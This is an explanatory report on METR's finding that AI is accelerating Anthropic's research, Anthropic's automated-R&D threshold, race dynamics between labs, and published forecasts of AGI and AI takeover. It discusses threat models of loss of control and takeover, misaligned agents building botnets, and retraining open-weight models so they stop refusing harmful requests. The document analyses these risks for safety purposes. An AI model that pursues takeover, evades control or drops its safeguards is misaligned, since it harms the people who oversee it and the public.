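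METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated, how much of the acceleration was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's summary of the data it received, which included benchmark scores for internal models, records of training compute and efficiency, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, and surveys of how much AI helped each team. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

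The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. To place models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as public ones, METR could use the date most employees gained access. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

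METR's overall judgement also draws on other evidence. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted parts of the report, which originally ran to about 100 pages.

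### How reliable the figure is

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 allows only for uncertainty in each model's score. METR also tried different assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. The results ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make the recent speed-up look too large. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

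The rise might also have been a single jump, with no change in the rate of progress. thezvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue this about Claude Mythos. If a danger threshold were 48 months away at the old pace, a one-off jump worth six months would bring it to 42 months, while a permanent doubling of the pace would bring it to 24. The unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible, because a single jump doesn't explain why later models kept the faster pace.

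Anthropic's own estimates were lower than METR's but also showed a speed-up. According to thezvi, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more about six weeks before METR's report. The card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7. These figures make one as low as 1.1 harder to believe, though they don't independently confirm METR's because they come from the same company and overlapping data.

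A more serious problem is that the AECI mostly measures tasks whose answers a program or another model can check. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR accepts that progress on messier work may not have sped up as much. Naam's figures for the real research tasks at OpenAI and Google are some evidence that it hasn't. But METR's estimate could also be too low. Its list of limitations, translated in uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, includes signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, and that the AECI had at times understated growth in real-world effects.

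A figure near two is a reasonable central estimate for checkable tasks at Anthropic, but it shouldn't be applied to other companies or to every dangerous capability. Designing a pathogen, for example, depends on laboratory results that no program can check in seconds.

### How much of it is due to AI

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

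If the 80% is right, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9 in METR's figure of 1.9. Without it, Anthropic would still be progressing at 1.18 times its old rate, so the AI R&D acceleration is

1.9 / 1.18 ≈ 1.6

This is lower than the headline figure because it excludes the other causes. It also leaves out any help AI was already giving before October 2025. Progress can speed up without the feedback loop too, and Epoch AI found that the arrival of reasoning models had already sped it up in 2024.

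The employees' estimates are much higher. In informal Slack polls, they used emoji reactions to estimate how much faster the best internal model made their work. The average answer in October was about twelve times, roughly double what staff had said about Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers, and because speeding up individual employees doesn't necessarily speed up the company by as much.

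Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had made a similar complaint about Anthropic's earlier survey, asking what the question was and how long people had spent answering it. An employee could answer "twelve times" by considering only the coding they now hand to an agent and not the rest of their work. Cotra points out that twelve is surprisingly close to the tenfold gain in labour that her calculation requires. That is only mild support, since different assumptions about labour and experiments would have put the required gain at 5 or 39 times.

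### Whether the loop will keep accelerating

AI can double a company's rate of progress without making that rate keep rising. The rate keeps rising only if each new model speeds up research by a larger factor than the one by which the next model is harder to build. Suppose that the current model took six months to build, that each generation is 1.3 times as hard to build as the one before, and that each new model makes the company 1.5 times as fast. The time per generation then changes by a factor of 1.3 / 1.5 ≈ 0.87, so the next two models take 5.2 and 4.5 months. If each model makes the company only 1.2 times as fast, the factor is 1.3 / 1.2 ≈ 1.08, and the next two models take 6.5 and 7.0 months, so progress slows even though AI is speeding up research.

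METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, data, and compute for training and experiments, and found none that would prevent further progress in the next twelve months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident in its conclusion. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion.

Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR's figure is an average over one year at one company, and it can't show whether each new model speeds up research more than further progress gets harder. The acceleration is also limited because people still direct the work. METR learned that Anthropic's research was faster mainly because AI assisted its staff, and that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. But METR saw signs that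 fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role, which could remove that limit.

Analysts who adjust a forecast for AI speeding up AI research can easily count the effect twice. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the task horizon grows from 40 hours to 167 hours in about 7.4 months. Dividing that by 1.9 gives 3.9 months, which is too short because the trend already includes models built with AI's help. Only acceleration after the period the trend covers should shorten the forecast. If the doubling time fell from 3.6 to 2.7 months tomorrow, for example, the task horizon would reach 167 hours in about 5.6 months.

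### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways a company can meet the threshold for automated research in the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's policy on severe risks. One is to have a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for AI to double the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two would have at baseline.

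Anthropic sets a demanding baseline, comparing its pace both with what it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it made without that help. Suppose a company used to gain 10 points in an average year and 13 in its best, and now gains 20. It has doubled its average pace but reached only about 1.5 times its best. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

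In May 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument for it. It considered the report's employee survey weak evidence, and said the argument overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially while people still did part of it. METR instead relied on its own tests and on the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's argument depended substantially on non-public evidence, such as internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

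Over the next few months, the answer to whether Anthropic had reached the threshold changed several times.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | Research is faster, but by less than a factor of 2 |
| August | Anthropic's private version | Best estimate just under 2, but more than 2 is plausible |
| 2 November | Anthropic's stock-market filing | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
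| 5 November | METR's review of the August report | Anthropic had plausibly crossed it by 15 July |
| 6 November | Cotra | Anthropic appears to have crossed it |
| 9 November | Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, though the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic's amended filing | The company has met it, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

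METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. "Less than 2" was accurate, but readers could have taken it to mean 1.3. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the July models had not crossed the threshold.

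Cotra based her opinion on METR's public report and Anthropic's policy. She works at METR but had no part in the study and did not see the unredacted version. An estimate of 1.9 with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 can't establish that the true figure is above two, particularly since the comparison period may have been slow for Anthropic. But the policy applies when Anthropic observes *or expects* a doubling, so Cotra's reading was reasonable. Anthropic reached the same conclusion four days later, based on its expectations.

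The filing and the system card are compatible, because the filing concerns the company's expected progress and the system card concerns a single model. The filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them, so outsiders can't check the forecast that led Anthropic to consider the threshold met. Forecasts are still worth using, because by the time benchmark scores show an acceleration, the research that caused it is over. Anthropic has admitted that it noticed an earlier acceleration only after it had happened.

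Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop. Its policy calls for recording critical development work and using AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also calls for more security research and regular tests of whether models have aims their developers didn't intend. Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but won't commit to following them on its own.

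OpenAI's April 2025 framework sets different thresholds. A model reaches High for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. One way to reach Critical is for AI to produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to keep doing so for several months. A company progressing at 1.9 times its old pace would be at about Anthropic's threshold but far below this fivefold one. Reports that OpenAI has rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High for self-improvement are unconfirmed. Even if confirmed, the rating wouldn't establish how fast OpenAI as a whole is progressing, because it describes only the help a model can give.

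### How a faster leader changes the number of projects near danger

If only the leader speeds up, it reaches a danger threshold sooner and has fewer rivals close behind when it does. Suppose that two projects each gain one point of capability a month and that the follower is four months, or four points, behind. The leader then doubles its pace and the follower doesn't. If the follower starts at zero, their positions after a year are

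leader: 4 + 2 × 12 = 28

follower: 0 + 1 × 12 = 12

The leader passed 12 points after four months, so the lag is now eight months. The gap has grown from 4 points to 16. At its own pace, the follower would need another sixteen months to reach the leader's present level.

If the danger threshold is at 28 points, the leader crosses it after 12 months and the follower after 28. Without the speed-up, they would have crossed it after 24 and 28 months. The speed-up halves the leader's time to danger, but it also lengthens the period in which the leader is the only project over the threshold, from four months to 16. A regulator planning for the next 18 months would have one project to deal with instead of none, while a regulator planning for the next 30 months would have two with or without the speed-up.

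The size of the effect depends on the leader's pace. The table applies the calculation to METR's benchmark estimate and to the lower and higher figures that METR wouldn't have found surprising.

| Leader's pace compared with before | Lag after a year | Gap in points after a year | Growth of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 5.8 months | 7.6 | 1.9 times |
| 1.9 times | 7.8 months | 14.8 | 3.7 times |
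| 3 times | 9.3 months | 28 | 7 times |

Copying could cancel much of this. If a follower makes no discoveries of its own but can reproduce anything the leader has within four months, then after a year it is where the leader was four months earlier, at 20 points instead of 12. The lag stays at four months however fast the leader goes. The gap in points doubles to 8, because the leader now gains twice as much in those four months. But the follower crosses the danger threshold after 16 months, a year earlier than if it had worked alone.

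Most followers both do their own research and copy the leader. Suppose each originally accounted for half of the follower's pace, and the part from copying rises in proportion to the gap because a leader further ahead offers more to learn. After a year the lag is about five months, and it never exceeds six. The follower crosses the danger threshold after less than 18 months. Even partial copying therefore removes most of the extra time that the leader's acceleration would otherwise create.

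Followers can also speed up their own research with AI, including models they rent from the leader. Google, for example, may already be accelerating. Freedom Bunker quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick as seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement" in September.

The record so far is closer to the copying case, with no clear sign that the lag has doubled across the industry. If Anthropic had doubled its pace in October 2025 and everyone else had kept their old pace, a project four months behind would have been eight months behind a year later. Yet Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind the public frontier when it came out in November 2026. In his essay at the end of that month, Amodei wrote that the leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

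That evidence mostly covers public models, however, so it leaves out any hidden lead a company has from unreleased ones. A follower also can't copy answers from a model it can't use. Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse. This pause keeps the models' answers away from competitors, and if Anthropic still uses the models for research, its hidden lead can grow.

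Anthropic has also slowed its own work. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, though smaller research projects continue, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). It also now waits 14 days before letting each new frontier model help with research on its successors, except for safety work. Amodei wants a law that would require all companies to wait 60 to 90 days.

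A wait of 60 to 90 days could weaken the loop considerably. Anthropic finished training the three unreleased models listed by The Indian Express about six weeks apart, so with a wait that long, it would usually have trained the next model before it could use the last one for research. A 14-day wait would leave about two-thirds of the six weeks for that work. If only the leader observed the longer wait, its rivals could use the time to catch up. The leader would then approach the threshold more slowly, but more projects would be close to it.

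## Comparing the forecasts people give

Published forecasts of when AI will become extremely capable or dangerous range from early 2027 to 2050. The forecasters disagree, but their dates also differ because they are predicting different events under different conditions.

### What each forecast is about

The AI Futures Project, a small research group founded by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts technical milestones. It revised its dates on 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its study of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) focus on the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which is roughly an AI good enough that an AI company would do better to "rely solely on automated AI researchers" than to employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They think a SAR will probably arrive in 2027. The blogger Zvi quotes Lifland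 as saying that his median had been about 2030. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks (TED-AI) will arrive before 2028.

Paul Christiano, who led safety work at CAISI until this year, sees a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). By takeover he means a loss of control in which AI systems make the decisions on Earth, as humans do today, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as helpless as one person against the US military. He also sees meaningful risk within six to 12 months, though BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he said six to 18 months the next evening.

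Christiano was more precise in an interview quoted by Zvi (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, giving "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow. He put the risk of losing control in that year nearer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go at full speed. These figures are consistent with his view that building AI as fast as possible would make a takeover about 50% likely, since a third times a half is about 17%.

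Amodei's forecast of "six to 12 months", from September, is about what AI could do. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he warned that powerful misaligned agents could create persistent botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within that time. Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026) describes a swarm that could take over the entire internet, and adds the condition that safeguards don't improve. Neither newspaper gives a probability. If no such attack happens by the end of September 2027, Amodei could still have been right about what the agents were capable of.

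For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts and superforecasters when most panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. To qualify, the AI would have to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, has two questions with different definitions of general AI.

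| Forecaster and date | Event | Condition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | SAR | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | TED-AI | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Christiano, in Zvi, November 2026 | Superintelligence | Development doesn't slow | About 1/3 within a year |
| Christiano, in Zvi, November 2026 | Loss of control | None | About 10% within a year |
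| Amodei, in The Indian Express, September 2026 | Agents that could cause damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars | Agents are misaligned and powerful enough | 6 to 12 months, no probability |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | It happens before 2100 | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | None | August 2028 |
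| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | None | October 2032 |

All of these are forecasts for the first project to get there. None estimates how many others will be close behind.

People may also find it hard to judge whether a forecast's conditions were met. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei called Anthropic's six-week training delay "very substantial" in such a close race, while the AI Futures Project wants a slowdown of many years. If no SAR exists by the end of 2027, some people will say that the forecast was wrong, and others will say that its condition wasn't met.

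### Differences in definition

The two Metaculus forecasts give a rough measure of how much a definition matters. Both come from the same day, with about 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters, but their dates are four years apart. Only the question with the later date depends on progress in robotics, because it requires, among other things, that the system can assemble a complicated model car.

Definitions explain much less of the gap between the AI Futures Project and the expert panel. TED-AI has to beat top experts at virtually all tasks, while the panel's AGI has to beat only a 90th-percentile professional, but in every occupation. The AI Futures Project therefore gives a much earlier date for something that is probably at least as hard. The panel's definition also requires most panellists to agree that AGI has arrived, but reaching agreement might add a year or two to the panel's date and could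 hardly add twenty.

The panel's condition makes its forecast look earlier than it is. The median panellist gave an 80% chance that AGI will arrive before 2100, and 2050 is the median date if it does. The chance of AGI by 2050 is then roughly

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

so the date at which AGI becomes more likely than not is later than 2050. This is only approximate, because the two medians may come from different people.

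The forecasts were also made at different times. The panel answered in April and May, before METR's study. According to Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, Lifland's median for TED-AI in January 2026 was about 2035, 15 years before the panel's date. His group's 35–65% chance before 2028 implies a median around 2028, so the gap is now about 22 years. If the panel hasn't changed its mind, about a third of that gap has opened since January. The rest must come mostly from different beliefs about how fast AI is progressing and whether it will speed up its own progress.

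### The assumed trend

One of the AI Futures Project's earlier revisions shows how sensitive a date is to the assumed trend. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) forecast the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. He shortened his estimate of the task horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and cut the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years of work to one.

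The extrapolation formula gives a rough idea of which change mattered more. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, which implies an 80% horizon of about three hours if β is 1. With a working year of 2,000 hours, the time to an Automated Coder is

old assumptions: 5.5 × log₂(6,000 / 3) ≈ 60 months

new doubling time only: 4 × log₂(6,000 / 3) ≈ 44 months

new required horizon only: 5.5 × log₂(2,000 / 3) ≈ 52 months

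The faster trend makes the forecast 16 months earlier, and the lower threshold makes it about nine months earlier. The trend therefore matters nearly twice as much as the threshold in this calculation, though the group's own model is more complicated.

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had become less happy with this method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they admitted that nobody knows which task horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They now preferred to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers, by assuming that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. For example, if AI makes engineers three times as fast, uplift minus one is two. If that doubles every six months, it will reach eight after a year, and the engineers will be nine times as fast. This method avoids having to convert task horizons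 into how useful the AI is, but it depends on uplift estimates that come largely from the engineers themselves.

### How much weight to give AI R&D acceleration

Since 2025, the group has changed its mind mostly about how much AI speeds up AI research. Its December 2025 model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model did. A significant reason was that the forecasters expected less acceleration before that point. Eleven months later, METR's study indicated a good deal of acceleration, and the group moved its dates earlier.

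Lifland and colleagues interpret METR's results as showing a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive in the group, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 had been less than 4%. They then forecast the SAR in several ways.

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only simulated futures that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
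| Straight-line extrapolation of recent progress in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the extra uplift from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Growth in the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The straight-line method gives 2027 even though it assumes that automation produces no further acceleration. The full model includes further acceleration and gives a date five to seven months earlier, partly because it usually starts from a higher level of research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. So if a forecaster accepts that the recent pace will last, further acceleration changes the date by only months.

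The February date deserves the least trust. The model gave the observed speed-up less than a 4% chance, so the forecasters kept only a small and unusual fraction of its simulated futures. Such an unlikely result may mean the model is wrong, in which case its unusual futures aren't a good guide either. The forecasters looked for a mistake in the model but reached no strong conclusion. They also published quickly and warned that the post might contain errors.

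Sceptics question whether the pace will last. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, less of the acceleration comes from a self-sustaining feedback loop, and it could fade when spending growth slows. Zvi accepts that AI is speeding up research but puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 a little under 50%. Barring a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

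Christiano says heocently changed his mind because of METR's study and AI's performance on research tasks in mathematics and computer science. In his second lecture, he argued that AI had produced more mathematical advances in October than the previous decade had, and asked what would happen if machine learning did the same. He concedes that machine learning is messier and that its experiments need more computing power. Mathematicians can check a proof without a data centre, so any surge in machine learning advances will probably be weaker.

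### Track records

The AI Futures Project's best-known work is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI automates its own development in 2027. Its timeline was faster than its authors' median forecasts. According to Longterm Wiki, Lifland's median forecast for TED-AI was then about 2031.

The early checks were favourable. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a forum essay, found that everything the scenario had predicted for August 2025 had essentially happened by the end of September, about a month late, though it noted that these were the easiest predictions to verify. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable quantities were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace.

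Second Thoughts objected that this figure mainly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction. The graders estimated that uplift was only 17% of what they had predicted, and revenue 80%. According to a reply there, revenue has since passed the prediction. In November the group calculated that acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Uplift may have grown very quickly in nine months, but the shift from behind to ahead also depends on METR's central estimate, and METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of only 1.3.

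Kokotajlo has a longer record than most forecasters. In 2021 he wrote a year-by-year story of AI up to 2026, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" as a history up to 2025. The post's author helped write *AI 2027*, so this isn't an independent verdict.

Lifland's median for TED-AI moved from about 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, then to 2035 in January 2026, and is now close to 2028. Good forecasters change their minds, but a median that moves by seven years in ten months shouldn't be treated as accurate to the year.

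The Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert on its panel is substantially underestimating progress. In its 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. These underestimates are a good reason to move the panel's 2050 forecast earlier, but they don't show by how much, because a high benchmark score is much less than outperforming professionals in every occupation.

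Specialists in AI risk have also underestimated the pace of AI progress. Christiano says his most obvious error was expecting AI to move much more slowly than it did. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But forecasts of practical usefulness have often been too high. Naam calculates that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimates, by a factor of more than 100, the length of real research tasks that AI can do.

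Anthropic predicted that "powerful AI" would arrive by early 2027. Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes such AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave the company credit for making a prediction, said a more precise one would have been better, and argued that it was unlikely to come true.

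### Forecasts of specific dangers

A forecast of AGI is little help in predicting when a model will help someone make a biological weapon. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about this directly in *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a team of top virologists at troubleshooting laboratory work.

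Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level after 2030. The institute then found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it in 2025, so those experts' forecasts for the capability were at least five years too late.

Forecasters may, however, have overestimated AI's effects. They had expected it to more than double the completion rate in the laboratory trial with novices, some of whom used o3, but the rate didn't rise. Evidently a model could match virologists on a written test and still not help beginners enough to improve their results, though the trial was too small to rule out a real benefit.

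Nobody can yet check the 1.5% estimate. At that annual rate, such an epidemic would happen about once in 67 years. A year without one would have a probability of 98.5%, compared with 99.7% at the lower rate of 0.3%, so it would hardly favour one estimate over the other. Forecasts of capabilities are much easier to check than forecasts of catastrophes, which is a reason to ask experts for both.

Christiano's figures have the same problem. *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) gives the risk of irreversible loss of control as 4% over one year and 15% over three. Two months later, his one-year figure was about 10%. Even if no takeover happens by November 2027, both one-year figures could have been reasonable. He says he uses such numbers to communicate how big he thinks the problem is, and that he doesn't have a model behind them that gives stable estimates.

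### What forecasters stand to gain

Amodei acknowledges in his September essay that people accuse Anthropic of hype and of regulatory capture, meaning that it wants rules that would protect it from competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, accused it of regulatory capture after Amodei's November essay. He argued that rules aimed at companies that can afford many lawyers let the incumbents write the rules and keep others out. Le Pogam has an interest too, since stricter regulation could hurt start-ups like his.

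The suspicion that these warnings are marketing rests on their timing. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. By warning that a product may soon be powerful enough to threaten the world, a company also tells investors that the product is powerful. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% when it announced its delay and waiting period on 30 November. One day's trading can't show why investors bought, but it suggests they didn't expect the measures to cost the company much.

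Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, by contrast criticizes the company for doing too little. He compares the race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and a 14-day wait to slowing down to 85. On this view, Anthropic would do far more if it believed its own warnings. But a company can believe a warning and still do little because its rivals would overtake it, so weak action is poor evidence that the warning is insincere.

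A company's incentives also depend on its audience. It may want to sound alarming in an essay that calls for regulation, but less so in a risk report, where alarming findings can trigger its own safety commitments. METR thought that Anthropic's public risk report in August understated the company's acceleration, whereas the charge of hype would lead one to expect exaggeration.

Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence of sincerity than essays. Zvi reports in *AI #195* that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone, has pledged to donate his equity. The pledge makes it hard to accuse him of trying to raise the share price for his own gain, but it isn't evidence about whether he's right.

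Forecasters outside the companies have commitments of their own. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, and an early date strengthens the case for one. Christiano sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and leads an AI safety organisation. Neither has an obvious financial reason to help Anthropic sell shares, so their agreement with Amodei is some evidence for his forecast. It is weaker evidence than three independent opinions would be, because both revised their forecasts partly in response to the same METR study, which relied on data from Anthropic.

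## Small, hidden and specialised projects

Most forecasts concern a handful of large companies, because those have the most chips and the best benchmark scores. But a small model trained only on biology could also be dangerous, and so could a system that somebody has built by modifying or combining other companies' models. A government could be training a dangerous model in secret, or a small team could have found a way to build one with few chips.

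### Specialised biological models

Biological models learn from DNA, proteins and other molecules, whereas chatbots learn mainly from text. Scientists use these models to predict what a mutation will do or to design new proteins, which helps them develop medicines and vaccines. The same abilities could help a skilled person make a pathogen or toxin more harmful. Company thresholds for novices don't cover this threat, because the user is already an expert.

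These models need little compute. Evo 2, released in 2025 by the Arc Institute in California, is among the largest. It has 40 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. Training usually takes about six operations per parameter for each letter, so the total is roughly

6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is less than a quarter of the European Union's threshold and about 1/450 of the 10²⁷ FLOP that EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) gives for leading general models. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report biological models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of the threshold for general models.

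RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 leading biological tools for their *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025). They put 13 in the group of greatest concern, and eight of those were fully open, so anyone could download and change them. The ratings are expert judgements of how useful the tools could be to someone with bad intentions, and don't show that anyone could cause a disaster with them.

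There are good reasons to doubt that small, specialised projects could reach dangerous capability. A biological model's predictions are often wrong, so its user has to test them in a laboratory, which takes skill, equipment and time. Some developers also leave data on dangerous viruses out of training, as the Arc Institute did with viruses that infect humans. This precaution is weaker for an open model, because other people can train it further on the missing data. Users may also need less skill as general-purpose agents learn to run specialised software for them.

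To find these models, an assessor can check a new model's training data and whether its developer is releasing the weights, and test how much a general-purpose agent can do with it. These checks are more useful than counting chips, which can't identify such models. Companies that make DNA to order can also screen orders, whichever model the customers used.

### Open-weight models that other people modify

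Retraining an open-weight model can teach it new skills and stop it from refusing requests, so a modified model could be more dangerous than the one its developer tested.

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained copies of it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as a well-funded attacker might (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The copies still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its High threshold in both fields. In biology they were at most slightly ahead of other open-weight models.

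So at least in that case, modification didn't bring a lagging model up to the frontier. But the result comes from a company testing its own product, and it covers one older model. Today's open-weight models also need less improvement to be dangerous. Kimi K3 could already finish The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack, so an attacker who wants that ability only has to make sure the model doesn't refuse.

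Each modified copy of Kimi K3 is another place where someone could misuse the model, but it isn't a new project. To find out how dangerous an open-weight release is, an assessor should test a copy that has had further training of this kind, because the refusals in the developer's version are a poor guide to what later users will get.

### Systems assembled from other companies' models

A company can also combine existing models without changing them. Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up founded in 2023, launched such a system, Fugu, in June 2026. Sakana claimed that the stronger version, Fugu Ultra, matched Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos Preview without using either. If that is right, a small company matched frontier models without training one itself.

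Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) explains the method. For the basic version, Sakana ran every model in its pool several times on questions with known answers, and trained a small model to predict which would do best. It then refined the small model's choices on longer programming tasks. Fugu Ultra writes a plan of up to five steps, specifying for each step the task, the model that should do it and the earlier results that model should be given. In training, a plan scored 1 if it led to the right answer, 0.5 if it was valid but the answer was wrong, and 0 if the software couldn't read it.

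The original pool included Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. Fugu Ultra beat all three on seven of 11 benchmarks, tied with the best of them on one and scored below the best on three. Its average lead was 1.5 points over the best of the three on each test and 4.2 points over Opus 4.8 alone. Someone who used the best of the three on each test would therefore have got almost two-thirds of the gain over Opus. Even the 1.5-point lead is uncertain, because Sakana took most of the other models' scores from their developers, who may have tested them under different conditions.

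Sakana also had Fugu Ultra run 123 experiments to improve the training of a small language model, which bears on whether such systems could speed up AI research. It reached an average error of 0.9774 over three attempts, against 0.9781 for the best single model. This difference is smaller than the variation between attempts (standard deviations of 0.0019 and 0.0011), so it could easily be chance.

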